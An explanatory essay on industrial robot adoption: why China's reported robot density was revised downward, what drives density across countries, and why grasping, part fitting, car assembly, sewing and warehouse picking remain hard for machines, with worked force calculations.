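### Why China's robot density fell from 567 to 166

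Robot density is calculated from the number of robots and the number of employees, and the employee count has caused more problems than the robot count. In November 2024 the IFR gave China a density of 470 for 2023, third in the world. In September 2025 it published a figure of 567 for 2024. In April 2026, the IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put the 2024 figure at 166 and ranked China 22nd.

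| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2023 | 2024 (September 2025 edition) | 2024 (April 2026 release) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 770 | 818 | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 419 | 446 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 295 | no figure | 307 | 323 |
| China | 470 | 567 | 166 | 193 |
| World | 162 | 177 | 132 | 152 |

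The drop in China's reported density came from a change in the IFR's count of Chinese workers, not from factories scrapping an unusual number of robots. The blogger ameliakmichael had found the problem before the correction, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, by working backwards from the published density. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 per 10,000 workers implies a workforce of about 37 million. The Chinese Statistical Yearbook gives a similar figure, 35.8 million, for manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units". This category omits private companies and rural ones because it dates from the planned economy, when private employers hardly mattered. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026), which republishes the IFR's densities, cites the same yearbook for China.

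China's 2023 economic census counted 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people in the sector. *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania* (2026), in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas, reports that the IFR now uses census data. The blogger's estimate of 167 robots per 10,000 workers is almost the same as the IFR's 166, partly by luck. The blogger divided the number of robots in 2023 by 105 million workers. The IFR's figure is for 2024, when China had about two million robots. It implies about 122 million workers, close to the census total with the self-employed included.

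The correction reversed a well-known ranking. IFR's *China overtakes USA in robot density* had reported that China passed the United States in 2021, with 322 robots per 10,000 employees. On the corrected basis, China had 193 in 2025, compared with 323 in the United States. Because China's workforce is so large, the correction also lowered the world average for 2024 from 177 to 132. The world average of 162 published for 2023 predates the correction, so comparing it with the 152 for 2025 makes it look as if density fell, when it actually rose.

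Other figures need similar care. South Korea's density fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in a year in which the country installed 30,000 robots. A real fall of 13 per cent is very unlikely. The 1,220 looks like the outlier, since the value for 2023 was 1,012. Employment data arrive late, and Müller warns that the IFR often has to use preliminary numbers and revise them. The world average density rose by 15 per cent in 2025 but the stock of robots rose by only 9 per cent, so the employment figures probably changed again. The figures for Germany, Japan and the United States have changed smoothly from edition to edition, so comparisons among those countries are the safest.

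### How many firms use robots

A country can have a high robot density even though most of its factories have no robots. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu et al., 2022) analyses the US Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey, which asked more than 300,000 firms in all sectors about their technology. About 2 per cent of firms had used robots between 2016 and 2018, but these were large firms that employed about 16 per cent of all workers. In manufacturing, about 9 per cent of firms had used robots, and they employed about 45 per cent of the workforce. Many of these employees never work near a robot, so the employment shares overstate how many people work with robots. Far more firms reported using "dedicated equipment" (machinery that does a particular job automatically) than robots.

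*The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2023) uses later Census data on the number of robots in individual plants. A plant's size predicted robot use much better than its age did. Plants were also more likely to have robots if others in the same industry and area had them. Some areas, which the study calls robot hubs, had far more robots than expected from their industries and employment, and these areas tended to have more integrators. Plants there can find engineers to install and repair robots, although integrators may also have set up where robots were already in use.

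Germany has the third-highest robot density in the world, but few workplaces there use robots either. In *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, Liuchun Deng, Verena Plümpe and Jens Stegmaier found from a national survey that only 1.55 per cent of workplaces had robots in 2018. In manufacturing the share was about 8 per cent, much as in the American survey, though the German survey counted plants and the American one counted firms. Robots were also very unevenly spread among the plants that had them. Germany's lead over the United States in density is therefore probably due more to the number of robots in its large plants than to wider use among small ones.

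In many operations, large car and electronics plants use robots about as much as present technology allows. Most plants without robots are small, and their main reason is the cost of an installed system, whereas carmakers that leave final assembly to people have different reasons.

### Industry mix, wages and age

Countries that make many cars and electronic goods should have more robots, since those industries buy the most. The IFR attributes South Korea's lead partly to these industries. Sweden and Finland have similar wages and old populations, but Sweden has a much larger vehicle industry. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) gives Sweden 392 robots per 10,000 employees and Finland 183.

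Denmark has no car plants, yet its robot density is 352, higher than that of the United States. It has a cluster of robot makers and integrators around Odense, which gives it the sort of local expertise found in the American hubs. In figures the IFR published for 2021, the American car industry had 1,457 robots per 10,000 employees, close to Germany's 1,500 and slightly above Japan's 1,422. The overall American shortfall must therefore come from other industries and from the smaller share of car making in American manufacturing.

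A robot saves more money where the workers it replaces earn more. Robot density follows this pattern in North America, where the United States has 323 robots per 10,000 employees, Canada has 242 and Mexico has 64. Wages predict density much less well among richer countries. American factory workers earn more than those in Japan, South Korea or Slovenia, but all three countries had higher densities in 2024.

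Ageing is the best-supported cause of the differences between countries. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that middle-aged workers do most of the manual work in production, so firms turn to machines when this group shrinks relative to older workers. Across about 60 countries from the early 1990s to the mid-2010s, they found that robots spread faster where the workforce aged faster. Differences in ageing accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in robot adoption between countries.

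A country with more robots might attract fewer young immigrants, or differ in some other way that affects both age and automation. To guard against this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which robots could not have influenced, and the link between ageing and robot use held. Within the United States, areas that were ageing faster also had more robot integrators. But ageing leaves about two thirds of the variation between countries unexplained. Finland, for example, has an older population than the United States but little more than half its robot density.

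### Chinese policy and Chinese robot makers

The IFR's president, Jane Heffner, attributes China's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. She is also a vice president at a robot maker, so she has some reason to praise governments that support the industry, but the facts of the policy are not in dispute. In 2023 the government set a goal of doubling robot density between 2020 and 2025. Density rose by 147 per cent on the revised figures, from about 78 to 193. Provinces and cities, including the factory city of Dongguan in Guangdong, have paid part of the price of robots bought by local firms. The current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, directs artificial intelligence research towards physical uses such as robots.

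It is harder to say how many robots the policy added. Over the same decade, Chinese wages rose quickly and the working-age population began to shrink, and both would have raised demand for robots even without subsidies. The IFR's forecast of 5 to 10 per cent yearly growth in China until 2029 is based largely on labour shortages. In Xinhua's *China rising as global robotics powerhouse, industry leader says* (2026), the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, credits both the strategy and the large, increasingly varied home market.

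Even after the correction, China uses more robots per worker than its wages alone seem to explain. Its factory wages are broadly similar to Mexico's, but it has three times as many robots per worker. It also has slightly more than Finland, where labour costs several times as much. Subsidies, the electronics industry and an ageing workforce could each be part of the reason.

Chinese robot makers have lowered prices and increased supply. Their share of the domestic market rose from about 28 per cent a decade ago to 57 per cent in 2024. It slipped to 55 per cent in 2025 because foreign suppliers' installations grew by 27 per cent and Chinese suppliers' by only 15 per cent. Foreign suppliers therefore accounted for more than half of that year's increase in installations, so cheap local machines cannot be the main reason for the record.

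### "Dark factories"

A dark factory is a plant that can run without production workers and so without lights. Fanuc, the Japanese robot maker, has run parts of its own production unattended since the early 2000s. A plant that the phone maker Xiaomi opened in Beijing in 2024 has drawn attention to China. Xiaomi says that the plant can make about ten million phones a year, running around the clock, and that every key process is automatic.

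The processes in such a plant suit machines unusually well. Placement machines have put components on circuit boards for decades worldwide, and conveyors and mobile robots can carry the boards to test stations that need no operator. Xiaomi also designs both the phone and much of the production equipment, so its engineers can change a part that is hard for a machine to fit. The plant started with two foldable models, far fewer than a contract manufacturer builds.

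Technicians still maintain and repair the machines, engineers prepare them for each new model, and workers at other companies make many of the components. "Key processes" is the company's own category and does not cover every operation. The plant is not typical of the company. At full capacity, it could have made about 6 per cent of the roughly 168 million phones the company shipped in 2024. Chinese car plants with dark body shops have the same limits as plants elsewhere, because most of their workers are in final assembly.

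### What China's speed shows

China installs about nine times as many robots a year as the United States, but it also has nine to ten times as many manufacturing workers. In 2025 it installed about 29 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, or about 34 if the self-employed are excluded, while the United States installed about 30. By this measure, Chinese factories are buying robots at roughly the American pace, and German and Japanese factories are buying them faster than either. The number of robots in use per worker has grown faster in China than in the United States because few Chinese robots are old enough to need replacing. Almost every Chinese purchase therefore adds to the total, whereas many American purchases replace worn-out machines.

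It is still remarkable that China has matched the American pace, because its wages are much lower. This shows that American firms could profitably use more robots if they had similar support, suppliers and engineers, at least in the industries where Chinese firms use them. The limit on American robot use is therefore economic, as Japan's lead over the United States in the 1980s also suggested. Foreign companies supplied 45 per cent of the robots installed in China in 2025, so Chinese factories do not depend on technology that others cannot buy.

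The evidence is much less informative about work that robots do poorly everywhere. Chinese engineers do not seem to have overcome the technical limits, since robots should then be spreading quickly through clothing, food and final assembly. Electronics, cars and metalworking still take most of the robots, Chinese textile firms bought almost none in 2025, and more than 100 million people work in Chinese manufacturing. Foxconn's plan for a million robots depended on automating assembly, and it fell far short.

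## Why grasping, fitting and sewing are hard for machines

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford University connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned already worked about as well and as fast as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and they often failed completely. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), the roboticist Hans Moravec rated these robot programs well below a six-month-old child.

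Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and grabbing things for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is a recent human skill, so people do the older tasks without noticing how difficult they are. The idea fits the early history of robotics, but it does not predict which factory jobs machines will take over. For example, spot-welding a car body is also physical work, and robots had taken over most of it by 1990.

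Ayres and Miller wrote in 1981 that picking standard parts out of a bin and fitting pieces of cloth together were trivially easy for people and extremely difficult for a robot. They thought this was because a programmer had to specify every detail of a robot's task in advance. A child can follow the instruction "put the nut on the screw", but a robot of the time needed a program that set out how to hold the nut and the screw and which path would keep the arm from hitting anything. Most real tasks also need corrections along the way, because parts arrive slightly crooked, bent or dirty. Small errors matter little while an arm moves through empty air, but once it touches something, friction and stiffness can turn them into dropped or broken parts.

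### Holding an object by friction

A gripper with two flat fingers holds an object by friction. Each finger can resist a sideways pull up to a certain limit, and beyond it the object slides:

largest sideways force = friction coefficient × squeezing force

The friction coefficient depends on the two surfaces in contact. It might be 0.5 for rubber on dry cardboard and 0.2 or less for oily steel. Engineers measure force in newtons, and a one-kilogram object weighs about 10 newtons.

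Suppose a gripper has to hold such an object between two fingers with a coefficient of friction of 0.5. Each finger must carry half the weight, about 5 newtons, by friction alone. Each must therefore squeeze with at least 10 newtons, since 0.5 × 10 = 5. The required squeeze changes quickly if one of these assumptions is wrong.

| Situation | Squeeze needed from each finger |
|---|---|
| 1 kg, coefficient 0.5, held still | 10 newtons |
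| The object weighs 1.5 kg | 15 newtons |
| The arm accelerates upward at 10 metres per second squared | 20 newtons |
| A film of oil lowers the coefficient to 0.2 | 25 newtons |
| Oil film and acceleration together | 50 newtons |

A grip force of 50 newtons would not damage a steel bracket, but it would crush a paper cup. For a single known part, engineers can find a good setting in a few trials, and robots have loaded machine tools this way for decades. Grasping becomes difficult when the next object may be heavier, slipperier or more fragile than the last.

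Errors of position cause other failures. If the fingers grip a 10-newton object two centimetres to one side of its centre of mass, its weight exerts a torque of 0.2 newton-metres. Two finger pads that each touch the object over a circle one centimetre across can resist only about a sixth of that torque at a squeeze of 10 newtons, so the object swings down and may slip out. A finger that pushes at too great a slant also slips. According to *Rigid Part Mating*, a set of lecture notes by the MIT engineer Daniel Whitney (2004), a contact slides when the sideways part of the force exceeds the friction coefficient times the part that presses straight into the surface. The finger therefore slips beyond about 27 degrees from the perpendicular at a coefficient of 0.5, and beyond about 11 degrees at 0.2. Squeezing harder does not help, because the sideways part of the force grows in the same proportion.

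People misjudge weights and surfaces too, but they correct the error in time. Nerve endings in the fingertips respond to the first tiny slip, and the hand tightens within about a tenth of a second. Ayres and Miller reported in 1981 that no robot on the market had touch sensors other than the simplest on-off switches.

Engineers disagreed about whether better grippers or better sensing would help more. In 1979 the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement institute, held a workshop for 31 researchers, robot makers and users. The group on grippers concluded that simple parallel jaws could grasp nearly any shape, citing what people can do with a pair of pliers, and thought researchers should work on the sensing needed to use such a gripper well. The comparison is fair, although a person using pliers still feels the load through the handles. Forty years later, a large robot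 maker told Sanneman and colleagues that the gripping hardware itself was an enormous challenge, and the interviewers concluded that gripping remained one of the most limiting factors in factory automation. One electronics manufacturer they visited 3D-printed a cheap gripper for each part to get around the problem. Suction cups hold parts without squeezing them, but they need a fairly smooth, airtight surface.

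### Fitting a peg into a hole

Much assembly work consists of putting one part into another, and engineers study it through the simplest case, a round peg and a round hole. Industrial arms are stiff by design, because a stiff arm returns to its taught points precisely. Stiffness is the force it takes to push the arm a given distance out of place, so

force = stiffness × position error

When a robot arm pushes a peg into a hole that lies 0.5 millimetres from its expected place, the edge of the hole forces the peg over by that distance. An arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per millimetre then pushes back with 200 × 0.5 = 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram load, which can bend a thin pin or crack a plastic housing. The main source of the error is usually a part sitting crooked in its tray or a hole the supplier drilled slightly off, rather than the arm, since modern arms can return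 to a taught point within a few hundredths of a millimetre.

A softer arm, with a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre, would push with only 2.5 newtons for the same error. But a two-kilogram tool would make that arm sag by four millimetres, and the arm would wobble after every movement. Whitney describes the same trade-off in force control, where low stiffness brings weak force signals, oscillation and uncertainty about position, while high stiffness gives strong signals but can make the control unstable.

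Whitney divides an insertion into stages. The peg first meets the chamfer, the bevelled rim that guides it into the hole, and then slides down with one point touching the wall. If the peg is tilted, it soon touches the opposite side at a second point. A peg 20 millimetres across, tilted half a degree in a hole 0.02 millimetres wider, makes this second contact after only 2.3 millimetres.

At this stage the peg can jam or wedge. It jams when the arm pushes in the wrong direction, so that the sideways part of the push presses the peg against the wall and creates more friction than the forward part can overcome. Lim (2022), in *On disengaging a peg from a hole*, notes that changing the direction of the push easily cures jamming. Wedging is worse, because friction holds the peg between the two contact points no matter how hard the arm pushes. By Whitney's rule, wedging is possible when the tilt,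 in radians, exceeds the clearance divided by the hole's diameter and then by the friction coefficient. For the 20-millimetre peg and a coefficient of 0.2, the limit is 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees, so a half-degree tilt could wedge it. A lubricant that halves the friction doubles the limit to nearly 0.6 degrees, and the same peg goes in. Goli et al. (2024), in *Jamming problems and the effects of compliance in dual peg hole disassembly*, point out that either failure can damage the parts and the robot.

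People deal with both problems by wiggling the peg with their fingers. An industrial arm cannot do this at full speed, because it has to move its own mass. For people and robots alike, the torque needed for a movement rises with the mass and with the square of the arm's length, and falls with the square of the time allowed. Whitney estimated that moving a person's whole arm takes about 85 times as much torque as moving only the hand through the same angle in the same time. He calculated that a peg moving at 250 millimetres a second, with an error of a little over a millimetre, needs corrections at up to 50 cycles a second, and concluded that no robot arm with a useful reach could make them.

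In the 1970s Whitney and his colleagues developed the remote center compliance, a springy mount between the arm's wrist and the gripper that absorbs small alignment errors. The springs make the peg move as if it were pulled by its tip rather than pushed from behind. When the rim of the hole presses on the tip, the peg shifts sideways without tilting, and when the walls twist the peg, it turns about its tip. Whitney measured hardly any resistance once the peg had passed the chamfer. The mount needs no sensors or software, and it reacts at once. But it corrects only small errors, it needs a chamfer wide enough to catch the peg, and a much longer or shorter peg needs a different mount.

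A robot can also fit parts together by measuring the contact forces and using them to correct its motion. Ayres and Miller observed that small position errors, which are hard to measure directly, can cause very large forces, which are easy to measure. Cameras help less during fitting because the parts usually hide the gap. In *Admittance Matrix Design for Force Guided Assembly*, Schimmels and Peshkin (1992) wanted to program an arm so that, at every possible misalignment, the contact force would move the part closer to its place. They noted that the force must contain enough information to determine which way to move. Friction obscures that information because several different contacts can produce the same force reading. Whitney also considered force feedback costly and slow.

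Some factories use robot arms with force sensors in their joints. Sanneman and colleagues report that these arms can place bolts by yielding to the forces they meet. A conventional arm would damage the workpiece unless it had the exact position of both the bolt and the hole. Companies gave mixed reports of the force-sensing arms, which still could not do some delicate tasks.

### The final assembly of a car

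Final assembly has these problems and others that inserting a peg does not. If the consultant's estimate in *Automotive Manufacturing Solutions* is right, people still do between 65 and 80 per cent of the work in Western Europe. An older survey, *From Fixed to Flexible* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1996), found a much higher share. It compared 43 car plants around the world in 1989 and again in 1993–94. Machines did only 1 per cent of the assembly work in the first period and 2 per cent in the second, compared with 63 and 69 per cent of the welding.

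Part of the difference between the two estimates is probably real and part comes from the method, so they do not show that automation has grown more than tenfold. MacDuffie and Pil surveyed plants around the world, not only in Western Europe, and weighted each assembly task by the labour it takes, whereas some carmakers just count steps.

The survey also found that the average plant had automated six assembly steps. About two thirds of the plants applied windscreen sealant and installed the windscreen automatically, and half mounted the wheels automatically. Engines and suspension came next, at 43 and 38 per cent. These parts are rigid and heavy, nearly every car needs them, and they go on from outside or below, where a robot has room.

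*AI-based Framework for Robust Model-Based Connector Mating in Robotic Wire Harness Installation* (2025) describes what a robot must do to plug in a car's cables. The connectors come in many shapes. Their sockets are in places such as the dashboard and centre console, where an ordinary six-jointed arm can hardly reach. The positions of the harness and sockets also vary by several millimetres. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per millimetre, an error of three millimetres would put a force of 600 newtons on a plastic plug. The researchers combined machine learning with a simplified installation process and tested the system on five types of connector in a centre console, a small sample of the plugs in a car.

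Wiring harnesses are hard for machines to make as well as to install in a car. Metal terminals have to be pushed into plastic housings, and in a flat ribbon cable several must go in together. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) reports that people still do most of this work by hand, because the terminals catch, spring back or lose their alignment before they lock. Methods developed for single wires cannot be applied directly to ribbon cables. Participants at the 1979 workshop had already complained that limp parts such as wires and cables were getting too little attention.

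Hoses and trim bend as well. A rubber hose has to stretch over a pipe slightly wider than its opening. The hose buckles if pushed from far back, so a worker holds it near the end and twists it while pushing. Twisting helps because friction acts against the direction of sliding, so less of it opposes the push once the hose is turning. A robot can make the same movement, but it must first find the end of the hose, which may hang anywhere. A trim panel snaps on with a row of hidden clips. Each clip must be pushed harder and harder until it clicks into place, and because the panel is thin, pressing in one clip can lift the one beside it.

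On most assembly lines the car also keeps moving. If cars are six metres apart and one passes each minute, the line moves at 100 millimetres a second. A robot whose controller reacts a fiftieth of a second late is two millimetres behind the car, four times the error in the peg example. Vibration and uneven conveyor speed add to the error. Engineers can stop the car at the robot's station, but then they need space and equipment to separate that station from the moving line.

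Carmakers that automated assembly often regretted it. MacDuffie and Pil saw plants remove machines for placing and bolting on wheels, and some automatic equipment failed up to 30 per cent of the time. Their data showed that automating body and paint shops reduced the labour needed per car, but automating assembly steps did not, because maintenance work offset the savings. They attributed the problems partly to poor equipment design and inexperience with maintenance, so the failures do not prove that machines of the time could not do the tasks.

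Many plants instead divided the work between people and machines. Aligning bolts takes touch, so workers at Toyota's Kyushu plant placed them and started the threads by hand, and a fixture then tightened them to full torque. Other plants used devices that lifted seats, doors or tyres into position for a worker to install. MacDuffie and Pil found that such equipment brought significant gains for relatively little money.

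Hyundai's plant in Georgia has more than 300 robots in general assembly, where most plants might have 30, according to a manager quoted by Hansen (2026) in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai's Georgia plant, but they can't do everything*. About 500 people work among them. Some supervise the machines, and others work seat belts into position or check that buttons snap into place.

In Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026), Lu Peng, who directs final assembly technology at the Chinese carmaker FAW, attributes robots' limits to preset programs and poor perception, much as Ayres and Miller did in 1981. Robots that learn from data may ease these limits. The article reports that Xiaomi's humanoid robots now succeed 98 per cent of the time at a station for self-tapping nuts, a task that involves rigid parts.

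### Why cloth is harder still

A programmer can describe where a rigid part is with six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. Cloth has no fixed shape, so six numbers are not enough. Describing a 50 by 70 centimetre shirt panel with one point every centimetre takes more than 3,600 points, each with three coordinates, or nearly 11,000 numbers. These numbers change whenever someone picks up the panel, and they depend on how it lay before, the weave and the humidity.

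A robot also gets little information from contact with cloth, because cloth folds when it meets an obstacle, whereas a stiff peg sends a clear force back to the wrist. A gripper can pull cloth but can hardly push it. Even lifting one piece from a stack is difficult, because the friction between the top two layers may be as strong as the friction between the gripper and the top layer, so two pieces can come up together.

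Sewing adds the problem of joining two flat pieces with differently curved edges, such as a sleeve and an armhole, into a rounded form. The operator has to keep the edges together as they pass the needle and stretch or ease one layer so that both layers end at the same point. Knitted fabric, like that used in T-shirts, also stretches under the operator's hands and springs back afterwards. Operators make these adjustments by sight and touch, several times a minute.

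Clothing factories have long had machines for certain steps, such as making buttonholes and attaching patch pockets. A clamp holds the cloth flat while the machine sews a fixed path. This makes the cloth behave like a rigid part, but only for one small operation. A person then has to move the piece to the next machine.

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a research project with clothing and machinery companies to automate the whole process of making clothes. The project ran until about the end of the decade, and the partners built prototype equipment for steps from cutting to pressing. It did not lead to an industry of factories without sewing operators, and Japanese clothing companies moved much of their sewing to countries with lower wages.

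SoftWear Automation, a company in Atlanta, has made the best-known attempt since. Scientists from the Georgia Institute of Technology founded it in 2012, according to Ashfaq's *Sewbot Technology Drives SoftWear Automation, Raises 20 Million Dollars*. The company says its research had funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and from the Walmart Foundation. Its machines, called Sewbots, use cameras to track the fabric and place the needle. Early products were flat goods such as bath mats and towels, which have straight seams and few pieces.

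T-shirts took longer to automate. Textile World's *SEWBOTS® Transforming The Sewn Products Industry* (2019) reported that the maker of Sewbots would soon release a line on which, according to the company, one operator could complete all 13 steps of a shirt in 162 seconds. At that speed, the line would make about 180 shirts in an eight-hour shift if it handled one at a time, and more if it worked on several at once.

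SoftWear now says in *WHY SEWLOCAL?* that its process sews a complete T-shirt from cut pieces, at prices that can compete with imports from low-wage countries. In August 2025 it raised another $20 million, in a round that *The return of the Sewbot!* (Wilson, 2025) describes as a new start for the company. The round was led by the Danish clothing group Bestseller, which had good reason to examine the machines closely before investing. SoftWear had by then raised just over $44 million in total, a small sum for an industry it estimates at $1.5 trillion. Automated T-shirt sewing exists, but after thirteen years the company was still looking for money to expand it. T-shirts are also among the simplest garments to sew, with no lining, zip or buttons.

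### Changing the product to suit the machine

Many engineers reply that a factory need not copy human hands, because designers can change parts that are hard for machines to handle. The 1979 workshop called for research on designing parts and products for assembly, and suggested a special grade of parts made to closer tolerances, so that defective ones would not stop the line. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, the Gartner analyst Pedro Pacheco says that to approach full automation, manufacturers must design the product so that robots can assemble it. The consultant Werner Geiger names some conditions, including clear reference points for position, defined joining points and a deliberate grouping of variants.

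Carmakers, for example, used to hold the windscreen in a flexible rubber strip, which workers had to ease over the metal edge of the opening all the way round. Manufacturers later glued the glass directly to the body. Automation was not their only reason, since gluing also made the body stiffer, but the change replaced the strip with a bead of adhesive that a robot can lay along a programmed path. The glass is rigid, and the soft adhesive takes up small errors, much as Whitney's springs do for the peg. Fitting windscreens was the most widely automated assembly task in MacDuffie and Pil's survey.

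Clothing makers have similar options. Since the 1990s, the Japanese company Shima Seiki has sold machines that knit a sweater in one piece, with no seams to sew. In 2016 the American inventor Jonathan Zornow had an ordinary robot arm sew a T-shirt from fabric he had stiffened with a water-soluble plastic, which washed out afterwards. CreateMe, an American company, joins fabric with adhesive rather than thread, so its machines can press flat pieces together instead of guiding them past a needle. *CreateMe, Avalo and Laguna Fabrics partner on AI-driven apparel production* (Singsit, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was working with two partners on a single automated system for all stages of clothing production. In September it was still strengthening its management to speed up commercialisation (Borneman, 2026, in the trade magazine Textile World). *Clothes can now be 3D printed directly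 onto you, for real* (Edwards, 2026) describes a robotic system from MIT researchers that makes a garment directly on the wearer's body.

Redesigning a product can remove a task, so that no machine has to do it the way a person does. But customers notice how a seam looks and stretches, and a fashion company that changes its styles every few weeks cannot spend a year redesigning each one. A carmaker that buys its harnesses and trim from suppliers has to work with those firms to redesign them. Redesign can also make the job easier for people, as BMW's four-part wiring harness did, and that weakens the case for a robot.

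## Why picking goods in a warehouse is hard to automate

Car makers know the shape of every part they fit. But according to *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, one online-retail warehouse may hold more than a million different products, and new ones keep arriving. The weights and sizes in the company's records are only approximate. Engineers call such a workplace an unstructured environment, because nobody can tell a robot in advance which object it will meet, where the object will be or what will be in front of it.

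Amazon deliberately stores different products together in the same bin. This fills the shelves more densely and spreads copies of a product over many pods, the tall fabric shelves that driverless vehicles carry around. It also makes several workstations less likely to need the same pod at once, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). People can tell a book from a bottle at a glance, but a robot has to handle a different mix of products in every bin.

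### Taking one item out of a mixed bin

To pick a paperback from a bin that also holds a bottle, a boxed game and a bag of socks, a robot has to find the book, clear other items out of the way, choose a grip, lift the book out, check that it is holding exactly one item, and put it down in the right place.

Robots rely on cameras to find an item, and many systems use cameras that also measure distance. Clear, shiny and black surfaces can give these cameras false readings. The same product can also come in different packaging. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports that at Amazon's 2015 contest, the same rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag, and the crayon boxes had two designs. Recognition errors also occur in tidier settings. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) describes a robot that stocked supermarket shelves and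 handled more than 98 per cent of 724 items successfully. Every failed pick came from misidentifying an item.

If other items cover the one a robot needs to pick, the robot has to move them. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest run in which the team's robot moved five items between bins. Two of these moves uncovered items that it then picked. In some cluttered bins, the items blocked one another and the robot could not get any of them out.

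Software next lists the places where the gripper could take hold and ranks them. In *Cartman*, Morrison, Tow and colleagues (2017) report a full-day test of the robot of that name, which won the 2017 contest, and sort its 168 failed grasps by cause. In 55 per cent of the failures, the robot had identified the item and could reach it, but the grip failed. Recognition errors caused 28 per cent. In the rest, another object was in the way or the item lay where the gripper could not reach, such as a corner.

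The arm must then enter the bin and remove the book without hitting the walls or the neighbouring items. Finding such a path was the most frequent difficulty for Hernandez and colleagues, whose software rejected many items because it found no collision-free path.

If a robot doesn't check what it picked, a customer might receive the wrong item, or two items instead of one. A pressure sensor in a suction gripper detects only that something is attached. Cartman therefore had scales under its containers and compared the change in weight with the known weight of the item. This check failed when a wrong item weighed the same as the right one, or when two items together weighed as much as a third item. A factory robot that packed bags into boxes also made double picks. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) lists grasping several bags and dropping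 one outside the box among its most common failures.

Putting an item down can also go wrong. The factory robot sometimes left a bag sticking out of its box. Hudson and colleagues describe a soft toy in a plastic bag that caught on the edge of a bin, folded downwards and slid to the floor. The robot did not detect the failure, because soft objects transmit too little force for its sensors to register.

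### How a suction cup holds an item

Most warehouse arms lift goods with suction. A pump draws air out of a soft cup that rests on the item, and the higher pressure of the air outside presses the two together:

holding force = pressure difference × sealed area

A suction cup 3.6 centimetres across seals about 10 square centimetres, or 0.001 square metres. At a pressure difference of 60 kilopascals, or 60,000 newtons per square metre, it holds with 60,000 × 0.001 = 60 newtons, the weight of a six-kilogram object. Even a perfect vacuum would give this cup only about 100 newtons, because atmospheric pressure is about 100 kilopascals. If the arm accelerates upward at 10 metres per second squared, the force needed to hold an object doubles, so at 60 kilopascals the cup can lift only three kilograms.

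A suction gripper needs only one exposed face of an item, whereas fingers need room on both sides. At the 2015 Amazon Picking Challenge, 13 of the 26 teams scored points, and eight of those 13 used some form of suction. The winning robot used only suction.

The formula applies only while the cup seals. Air flows through a mesh bag as fast as the pump removes it. If the pressure difference drops to 5 kilopascals, the same cup holds 5 newtons, enough to lift half a kilogram. Gloves leak in the same way, and loose marbles offer no surface to seal against. Cartman switched to a gripper with two plates for such items, but could not lift a wire-mesh pencil cup lying on its side with either tool.

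A suction cup seals well on a book's cover but lifts only the cover. The pages hang down, the book opens, and it may hit the shelf on the way out. Teams at the 2015 contest did pull out paperbacks this way, at the risk of damaging them. Loose plastic packaging wrinkles under the cup and lets air in. If the cup does seal, the contents slide to the bottom of the bag and swing. A badly placed cup can also tear the film or pull a box open.

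An item can peel off a suction cup even when the seal is good. If a 60-newton cup grips a stiff one-kilogram box about nine centimetres from its centre, the box tips and breaks the seal, although the same cup could hold six kilograms from the middle. Leverage similarly limits how well fingers can hold a part by friction. Amazon's arms carry several cups, and software selects which ones to switch on so that the force acts over a wider area.

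### Bringing the shelves to the pickers

Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, automated much of the work without solving any of these problems. Its robots follow a grid of markers on the floor, drive under a pod of shelves and carry it to a workstation, so pickers don't have to walk to the shelves. The robots never have to recognise a product, because the underside of every pod is the same whatever the pod holds. Kiva built a structured environment for transport and left the unstructured work of picking goods from the pods to people.

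Many pods hold the same product, so software still has to decide which pod a person should pick it from. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2023) describes how Amazon redesigned that software to make people and robots work together effectively.

The vehicles themselves have improved steadily. Tina (2026), who worked on them, writes in *Bellum Longum et Desertum* that in 2007 Kiva sold one model for medium loads and one for heavy loads. Amazon began using the heavier one in 2013 to carry goods that do not fit well into a tote, such as dog food. Its successors include the Hercules robots now used near Seattle. 虎嗅网 reports that Hercules has half as many parts as the previous generation and is about 20 centimetres high instead of 30, which leaves more room for stock. In 2017 Amazon installed Hercules at six European sites within three months.

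Mobile robots of this kind make up most of Amazon's fleet of more than a million. According to 虎嗅网, Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics division, said in October 2026 that the company had deployed only thousands of arms that can grasp goods or parcels. Fewer than one in a hundred of its robots can therefore do the grasping that picking requires.

Kiva's method also reduced the labor a picking arm can save. A person at a workstation can pick about 400 items an hour, so an arm that replaces them saves about nine seconds of work per item. Before Kiva, a machine that replaced the picker would have saved the walking too.

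### The Amazon Picking Challenge

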